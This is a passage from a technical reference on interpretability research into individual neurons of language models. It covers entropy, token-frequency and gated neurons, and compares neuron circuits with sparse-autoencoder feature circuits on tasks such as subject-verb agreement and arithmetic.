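In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the directions that feed into the unembedding have almost no effect on the logits. There is no obvious reason for this, since the unembedding turns only 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly it responds to each, revealed them. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. Dropout during training may help to create them. Of two 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had an unembedding that responded much less to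 its ten or so weakest directions.

Stolfo and colleagues then set each neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed in either direction. They measured the total effect with normalisation working as usual, and the direct effect with its standard deviation frozen at the value from the unmodified run. The two effects were much the same for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, freezing the standard deviation removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

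The share of a neuron's effect that passes through the scale is $1 - \text{direct}/\text{total}$. For example, if the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, the share is 80%. The share is also roughly 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. It is only 30–40% in Pythia and Google's Gemma, so the supposed entropy neurons in those models act mostly by changing the logits directly.

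The neurons seem to act as a hedge. One strong entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model was wrongly confident that "otherapy" would follow the token "Mes", and this neuron reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 has both effects.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the GPT-2 neuron on repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying the earlier occurrence. They used a sequence of 100 tokens followed by its repeat. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average on the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that copy repeated sequences brought the neuron's activation back close to its level on the first copy, so these heads help activate the neuron, which tempers the model's confidence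 in the copy.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model with little idea of what comes next can fall back on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move predictions towards or away from these frequencies. If $p_w$ is a token's frequency in the training text, the frequency direction is a list of adjustments to the logits:

$$f_w = \log p_w - \text{mean}(\log p).$$

If the logits equal $f$, each token's probability equals its frequency. The team again set neurons to their average activations, then restored the component of the logits along $f$ to its original value. If restoring it removes most of a neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron acts mainly by changing the logits along $f$. They found such neurons in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and also in a larger Pythia model and GPT-2 small.

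One of these neurons moves Pythia's predictions closer to the token frequencies, although its output weights suppress common tokens and favour rare ones. This could happen if Pythia already overpredicted common tokens. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's logits are twice the log frequencies. The model then gives the tokens probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Subtracting the log frequencies from the logits restores the original frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues also conclude that Pythia overpredicts common tokens.

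Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define confidence precisely. They used the entropy of the model's output distribution and its distance from the token frequencies as rough substitutes, and studied only neurons in the last layer.

### Neurons that switch off attention heads

An attention head sets how much weight each earlier token has at the current position. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the text's content. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head copies from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens.

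A head can therefore do almost nothing by attending to the first token. For example, the other tokens might together contribute a vector of length 1 if they received all the attention, and the first token a vector of length 0.05. The head's output then has a length of about 0.9 when 90% of its attention is on the other tokens, and about 0.15 at most when 90% is on the first token.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that single neurons control this switch. A head compares a query computed from the current position with a key computed from each earlier token. They scored each neuron-head pair by how strongly the neuron's output weights, passed through the head's query matrix, match the key of the first token. A high positive score predicts that the neuron, when active, will make the head attend more to that token.

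They tested how the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 affects a head in the next layer by deleting the neuron's contribution from that head's input only. As predicted, the head then paid less attention to the first token and its output grew, and the effect was larger when the neuron was more active. They showed similar effects in five more pairs of neuron and head, including pairs in which the neuron turns the head on. All of these pairs come from one copy of GPT-2 medium. The experiments establish how these neurons affect the heads, but they do not measure how much the model's predictions depend on those effects.

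### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) checked which neurons in Meta's OPT models were ever active over more than 20 million tokens of varied text. The models ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were never active. These dead neurons appeared only in the first half of the network and were more common in larger models.

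Many of the active neurons in the first half of the network responded to just a few tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time on up to five tokens, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 detectors, usually for variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The detectors in any single layer covered no more than 1,500 tokens, but all the detectors together covered more than 10,000 because later layers mostly covered different tokens from earlier ones. The team found similar patterns for sequences of two or three tokens (n-grams).

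Over 80% of the detectors had output weights that lowered the scores of the tokens that activated them, compared with about half expected for random vectors. The "weather" detector lowered the score of "weather" and raised those of "patterns" and "conditions". This differs from late-layer suppression, which lowers the score of a candidate for the next token. Voita and colleagues interpret it as removing the current token from the residual stream once it is no longer needed. Their interpretation is less certain than it would be for a last-layer neuron, because many layers lie between these detectors and the unembedding.

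Other neurons respond to position. Let $f_p$ be how often a neuron is active at position $p$ and $f$ its average over all $T$ positions. The team measured how much the position reveals about whether the neuron is active:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Voita and colleagues scored neurons by how much their activity depends on position in the text. A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69, and one that is equally active everywhere scores 0. They kept neurons that scored above 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the others, and together they covered every position. In models of 6.7 billion parameters or more, the patterns were vaguer. A small model that the team trained without position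 input still developed positional neurons, though not the regular ones.

These neurons do not respond to any textual pattern, and their output weights do not seem to favour any sensible group of words. They are a clear exception to the view that neurons act as a key-value memory.

Every OPT model uses ReLU, which outputs exactly zero when a neuron is inactive, so a dead neuron can be defined exactly as one that is never active. For an input of −4, GELU outputs about −0.0001 and Swish about −0.07, so with these functions researchers would have to choose a cut-off, and the count of dead neurons would depend on it. ReLU also affects the count because a neuron that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, so training cannot directly revive it, whereas smooth functions leave a small gradient.

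The 350-million-parameter OPT model also uses ReLU but had no dead neurons, so ReLU alone does not produce them. Voita and colleagues point out that this model normalises after each attention or MLP layer, while the other OPT models normalise before. Some neurons may only look dead because the sample is too small. If a neuron responds to something that occurs on average once in 20 million tokens, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of not containing it.

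### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has gate weights, linear input weights and output weights. The dot product of the gate weights with the residual stream passes through Swish or GELU. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified these neurons by comparing the directions of the three sets of weights, without running any text through the model.

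They measured the cosine between each pair of directions (1 if the same, 0 if perpendicular, −1 if opposite) and counted values beyond ±0.5 as aligned. Reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so only the size of the cosine matters in comparisons with the gate direction.

| Output weights compared with linear input weights | Output aligned with the gate weights | Output not aligned with the gate weights |
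|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the signal it reads, and a depletion neuron removes it. A conditional neuron of either type does this only when its gate detects a different signal. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron could strengthen the word "review" only when a verb is likely to come next.

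Across 12 models from six families, conditional enrichment dominated the early and middle layers, while the last layers tended towards depletion. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, about a quarter of neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Every neuron is assigned a class, but many are classed as "orthogonal output", meaning that they write in directions they don't read. Gerstner and Schütze found that even the outputs of these neurons tend to lean towards the directions they read.

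The gate weights and linear input weights are usually almost perpendicular, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also reports. They can still respond to the same direction. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron with these weights has a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, so it is more selective than a neuron that checks one coordinate twice. Gerstner and Schütze call this use of two different weight vectors double checking.

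A neuron doesn't always behave as its class name suggests, because Swish and GELU are slightly negative below zero. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron could have gate weights $(0, 1)$ and linear input and output weights both equal to $(1, 0)$. For the input $(2, 3)$, the gate gives $\mathrm{Swish}(3) = 2.86$, and the neuron adds 5.7 to the first coordinate. For $(2, -1)$, the gate gives $\mathrm{Swish}(-1) = -0.27$, and the neuron subtracts 0.54 from that coordinate, whereas with a ReLU gate it would leave it unchanged.

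Gerstner and Schütze noticed this in single neurons. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the weights of a depletion neuron for "again". But it reinforced "again" on the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next word. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) showed that such small reversals add up. In the middle layers of ten gated models, 53% to 91% of neurons had output weights that pointed in broadly the same direction as their linear input weights, and 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Together, the closed neurons subtract part of the layer's input. If a layer adds a vector to the residual stream, the next MLP layer cancels between 15% and 46% of it, averaged over directions.

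Researchers had interpreted this cancellation as one layer rejecting features proposed by the previous layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next layer cancels the previous layer's actual output less than it cancels that layer's output at a different token, which doesn't fit selective rejection. They also continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers went from −0.18 to 0.02, compared with −0.17 in a copy trained with the original function. The change also made the model's predictions somewhat worse.

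### Roles in other model families

| Role | Where researchers first studied it | Where else they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and suppression | GPT-2 | Pythia, OLMo, Llama 3.1 |
| Entropy | GPT-2 | Llama 2 and Phi-2; weaker in Pythia and Gemma |
| Token frequency | Pythia | GPT-2 |
| Switching attention heads on or off | GPT-2 | No replication in another family |
| Token detectors and positional neurons | OPT | GPT-2 |
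| Dead neurons, in the exact sense | OPT, except one model | Not defined for GELU or Swish |
| Conditional enrichment in early and middle layers | Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi | Not applicable to models without gates |

Prediction and suppression neurons have the broadest support. They changed with depth in much the same way across five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found them in Llama 3.1 without looking for them, while searching for small groups of neurons that matter for the same predictions. A language model labelled 19.5% of these groups as suppressing particular tokens, mostly in the latest layers, though Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong. One group consists of two neurons in layer 29. Removing both raised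 the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74.

Depletion, where a neuron's output weights oppose its input weights, is the clearest case of a finding that doesn't carry over between models. In GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network. In OPT, token detectors in the first quarter also suppress the tokens that trigger them. In gated models, depletion appears mainly towards the end. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models differ considerably inside from older ones, so a role found in GPT-2 shouldn't be assumed to exist at the same depth in Llama or Qwen without new evidence.

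## Circuits built from neurons and from autoencoder features (2023–2026)

Knowing what single neurons do doesn't explain how a model completes a task, because many components contribute to almost every prediction. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on the task. They first have to choose what to count as a component, and after 2023 many chose the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over neurons. A comparison published in 2026 suggests that neurons had done badly in earlier tests partly because researchers had treated the wrong values as neurons.

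### Anthropic's 512-neuron layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, which is about the simplest language model that has neurons. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text.

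The team trained SAEs on the layer's activations. If $a$ is the list of 512 activations at one token, the SAE computes feature activations $f_i$ and uses them to rebuild $a$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad a \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 with one entry per neuron. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$ keeps most of them at zero. An SAE could learn the neurons themselves as features, since a direction with a single nonzero entry corresponds to one neuron. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team analysed one with 4,096 in most detail.

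In blinded ratings, the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Some were also more specific than researchers would have thought to look for. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, which responded mainly to letters in such strings, digits in such strings, and strings that decode to ordinary text, respectively.

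The features did not capture everything the layer does. When the team replaced the activations with the SAE's version of them, the layer lost 21% of its contribution to predicting text. With the largest SAE, it lost only 5.5%. A layer of 512 neurons may also be an unusually bad case for neurons, since Gurnee and colleagues found that, on average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models.

### Feature circuits for subject–verb agreement

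Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison from single units to whole circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied how the smallest Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For this pair, the metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A unit's effect is the change in $m$ when the unit is given its activation from the other opening. Testing every unit separately would take too long, so the team estimated the effects with ten steps of integrated gradients and kept the units with the largest ones.

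To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every unit set to its average. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then $2.8/3.5$, or 0.8. They also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model alone. The same formula should then give a value near 0, because a high value means that the rest of the model can still do the task. This measure is called completeness, although it has nothing to do with the property of attribution scores that has the same name.

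Fewer than 100 SAE features and error units accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few features eliminated performance on the task, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

Features also helped repair a biased classifier. The team trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 features that contributed to its decisions, inspected them, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each job, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Accuracy at predicting gender from the classifier's output fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.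 The team also tried the repair with neurons, but could interpret essentially none of them. They instead used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, an advantage they had not given the features, and accuracy on profession still reached only 75.5%.

One weakness of these results as evidence against neurons is how broadly Marks and colleagues define the term. In a footnote, they define a neuron as any direction aligned with the coordinates of an internal vector, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. They decomposed the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, so their "neurons" were coordinates of those vectors. As explained at the start, there is little reason to expect such coordinates to be meaningful.

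The other weakness is that the feature circuits could include SAE errors, the parts of vectors that the features fail to rebuild. These errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Each error counted as one unit although it is a whole vector, so the team says that errors cannot be compared fairly with neurons. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough to read also did not explain everything. For example, the 86-unit circuit that the team interpreted for openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" had a faithfulness of 0.21.

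### Weaknesses of SAE features

If SAEs recovered the features a model actually uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same ones. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both had about 33,000 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

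They paired each latent with one in the other SAE so that the total similarity of all the pairs was as high as possible. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 to X and 0.8 to Y, while B has 0.85 to X and 0.3 to Y. Pairing A with its nearest neighbour X leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.2. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65. A latent counted as shared if matching by reading weights and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

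Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained on the Pythia layer. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single SAE probably misses features that another would find.

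SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty like Bricken's agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement in GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs. Agreement fell as SAEs grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. A trained model's weights fix its neurons, so they don't vary in this way. Retraining the whole model does change them, as the low share of universal neurons shows.

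The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across seeds carry most of what matters for rebuilding activations and predicting text. The other features each had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms. In a synthetic example, SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features. This would be expected if a model uses a whole plane, because many pairs of directions describe the same plane.

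A high automated interpretability score turned out not to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. As a control, Bricken's team had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the resulting model. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest, so they concluded that training had created much of the structure in the real features. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores don't reflect this difference. Part of the reason may be that a feature for one token is easy to describe. Neuron descriptions that rely on the same kind of score have the same problem. SAE features had also failed to beat simple baselines as probes.

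### Measuring neurons before the output weights

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the four sentence types of Marks and colleagues, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per type. They compared SAE features with the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and with the MLP activations, which are neurons in the sense used in this reference.

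With integrated gradients attribution, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness and completeness. Switching from outputs to activations removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't.

The scores fit this explanation. Activation scores had more extreme values than scores for other units, so a few of the highest accounted for more of the total effect. They were also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

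### Relevance patching

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. To close the remaining gap, the team switched from integrated gradients to relevance patching (RelP), an attribution method they developed at the same time as another group. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment.

RelP starts by running the model normally on a sentence. It then computes gradients as if some of the quantities from that run were constants:

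| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The vector divided by a measure of its length | The measure of length |
| Swish | $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function | $\sigma(z)$ |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions | The weights |

Holding these quantities constant avoids misleading local gradients. For example, Swish reaches its minimum of about $-0.28$ at $z = -1.28$. Its gradient there is zero, so the ordinary method would assign no attribution to its inputs. RelP treats Swish as multiplication by the constant $\sigma(-1.28) \approx 0.22$, so the full $-0.28$ passes back to the inputs.

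Gated neurons need one more rule because their activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose the gate receives 3 and the linear part is 2. The activation is $\sigma(3) \times 3 \times 2 = 5.7$. Multiplying the gate's input by its gradient gives 5.7, and so does the same calculation for the linear part, so together they receive twice the available credit. RelP halves the gradients at this step so that credit doesn't double each time it passes back through a gated layer.

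Finally, RelP multiplies each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation on the sentence $x$ and on its counterpart $x'$:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(i) = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}(x)}{\partial a_i}.$$

The team averaged these scores over the training pairs and took the $k$ highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They used the frozen quantities only to choose neurons. To measure faithfulness, they ran the original model with the other neurons set to their averages.

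The method does not count a neuron's effect on the scale in the normalisation step, such as that of entropy neurons, or its effect on attention weights, including that of neurons that switch off attention heads. If such neurons had mattered a great deal for agreement, though, the circuits should have failed the test on the original model.

### Neuron circuits compared with SAE circuits

With RelP, about 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. The paper's abstract gives the number of neurons that control agreement only as an order of magnitude, roughly $10^2$. These figures count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. RelP only slightly improved the circuits made of SAE features for MLP outputs and did not improve those for the residual stream.

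Some neurons in a 500-unit circuit for openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" have recognisable roles. The important neurons on the first noun and the preposition after it were mostly in the middle layers and often tracked the noun's number. One in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs" and a Russian word for "blue". The important neurons at the last noun, just before the model chooses the verb, were in very late layers and tracked the verb's number.

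The automatic description of the layer 17 neuron in Transluce's database refers to words that indicate "qualities or categories". The team saw that the neuron responds to plurals only after reading the examples that activated it most strongly. A circuit with few neurons can therefore still be hard to interpret.

The agreement result also held without paired sentences, when the team scored each neuron against an activation of zero. It held less clearly for the connections between neurons. A circuit that started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 connections, too many to follow by hand, to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

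### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Anthropic researchers traced this sequence using cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers with sparse features. Arora and colleagues then used 50 such questions to test whether the sequence also shows up in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

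For the Dallas question, they kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the total score for the model's five most likely answers. They excluded 12 neurons active on every task, leaving 257. From these, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Two neurons stood for Texas, two for Dallas or other Texan places, and three for saying "Austin". The other groups concerned states, capitals, and the step of naming a capital.

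They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Changing any group except the one for states altered the most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

One neuron in layer 23, whose description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had an effect across the whole dataset. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value changed the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, so in this case a single neuron controlled a step in the model's reasoning.

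The experiment shows that neurons can carry intermediate steps, but not that these 23 make up the whole mechanism. The team chose them by hand because their descriptions made sense, and did not explain the roles of the other 234.

A test on addition relied less on human judgement. The team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each digit, they found at least one neuron whose score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 if the score was lower for that digit. One neuron for sums ending in 2 had an AUC of 0.998.

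As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder when divided by 3, 7 or another number. Base-ten addition gives a model no obvious reason to compute most of these remainders, and they found almost no such neurons, apart from one for odd sums and one for multiples of five. Other researchers had already found last-digit neurons in this setting, and the new result is that these neurons affect the answer.

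### How far the neuron result goes

Neurons did worse than SAE features when attribution used integrated gradients but matched them when it used RelP, so another attribution method could change the ranking again. On a separate benchmark that scores circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as a simpler existing method's.

The agreement test covers only four sentence patterns, and the main comparison uses one model. The team also tested Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. In both, circuits built from neurons were again far smaller than those built from MLP outputs and came close to those built from SAE features. The team did not repeat the comparison on the small Pythia model, where Marks and colleagues had found neurons much worse, so it is uncertain how much of the original gap came from using MLP outputs and how much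 from the model.

Arora and colleagues compare circuits by size and accuracy, not by how easily people can understand them. A circuit of 200 neurons, many of them polysemantic, could be harder to understand than one of 200 SAE features. The team concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and say the field needs better ways to group and describe neurons. They argue for starting with neurons because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and they want new SAE methods to be compared against MLP activations as a baseline. Shilov and colleagues search for groups of neurons without choosing a task beforehand.

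### Training models to have readable neurons

Rather than searching for better units in a finished model, researchers can train a model so that its neurons are easier to read. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), which replaces the usual nonlinearity with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Each neuron keeps only a share of its input, and that share shrinks as the other neurons' inputs grow. Inputs of 4, 1 and 0 give outputs of about 3.7, 0.05 and 0, while inputs of 4, 4 and 0 give about 2, 2 and 0. This penalizes spreading a feature over several neurons. In blinded tests, people could readily interpret a larger fraction of the neurons, but many remained hard to interpret.

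Bricken's team later gave a reason why sparse activations alone can't prevent polysemantic neurons. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models could not store features as overlapping directions, but their neurons were still polysemantic. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

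In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few coordinates of the residual stream. Unlike those of an ordinary model, these coordinates can have meanings of their own.

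The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did it well when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

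These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Some units in the circuits still have several meanings, especially for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to models.

They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation type and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

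### Whether pruned circuits show what the model does

The search for small circuits learns which units to keep by reducing both the task error and the circuit's size, so it could produce a circuit that does the task differently from the whole model. A later replication on models trained on simple English stories mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found evidence of this problem.

One task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, took about ten units. The replication changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model trained on ordinary text would continue this way, yet about 30 units were enough to give the new answers reliably.

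Another task used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The searches used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that was accurate enough, but many of these circuits gave the wrong pronoun when both people had the same gender. The whole model was right in 81% of those same-gender cases.

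The replication set ablated units to zero, whereas OpenAI had set them to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. OpenAI's team had also tested its circuit for nested lists without relying on ablation. That circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the whole model stopped closing nested lists correctly when lists were very long, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

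Arora's neuron circuits are less exposed to this problem, because RelP ranks neurons by their estimated contributions instead of searching for whichever set gives the right answers. But the test of those circuits also sets everything else to its average, which can hide neurons that matter. If one neuron outside a circuit adds 2 to the metric and another subtracts 2, ablating both changes nothing, and the circuit seems complete without them. Ablating random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit would reveal such pairs, because some subsets would contain only one of the two.

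## Small groups of neurons reused across prompts (2024–2026)

Neurons that do the same job across many prompts would be more useful to find than a circuit, which accounts for one task. A single explanation would then cover all those prompts. Arithmetic is convenient for finding such neurons because researchers can generate every sum up to a given size and record a neuron's activation on each one.

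### Neurons that follow simple rules about numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models calculate with a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or recall memorised answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They kept only problems that the model answered correctly and in which each number was a single token, which in Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000.

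To find the important neurons, the team replaced one activation at a time with its value from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far probability shifted from the original answer to the different problem's answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the upper half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to produce the right answer when the others were held at their average activations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were important only for that operator.

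Many of these neurons follow rules that a person can describe. One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of those numbers. Others respond to only one of the two operands, for example when it is even, and mostly pass information to later layers.

Several rules together can give the answer even when no single rule does. Suppose the correct answer is 158. One neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for every number from 140 to 160, and a third for every number that ends in 8. Then 158 scores 3, and no other number scores more than 2. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

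They assigned a rule to a neuron if its most strongly activating prompts overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule picks out. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator matched at least one rule. A neuron can meet this loose standard and still miss many of the problems it should respond to. The team also wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and acknowledges that it reflects patterns people find easy to recognise.

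Ablation gave better evidence that the rules matter. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and accuracy fell more on problems that fit the rule than on others. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint from step 23,000 onwards. If the model had ever used a different method, it was no longer using it by then.

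### The same 28 neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then turning 14 into February in later layers. The model represents the months as points on a circle, but it does not find the answer by moving halfway round.

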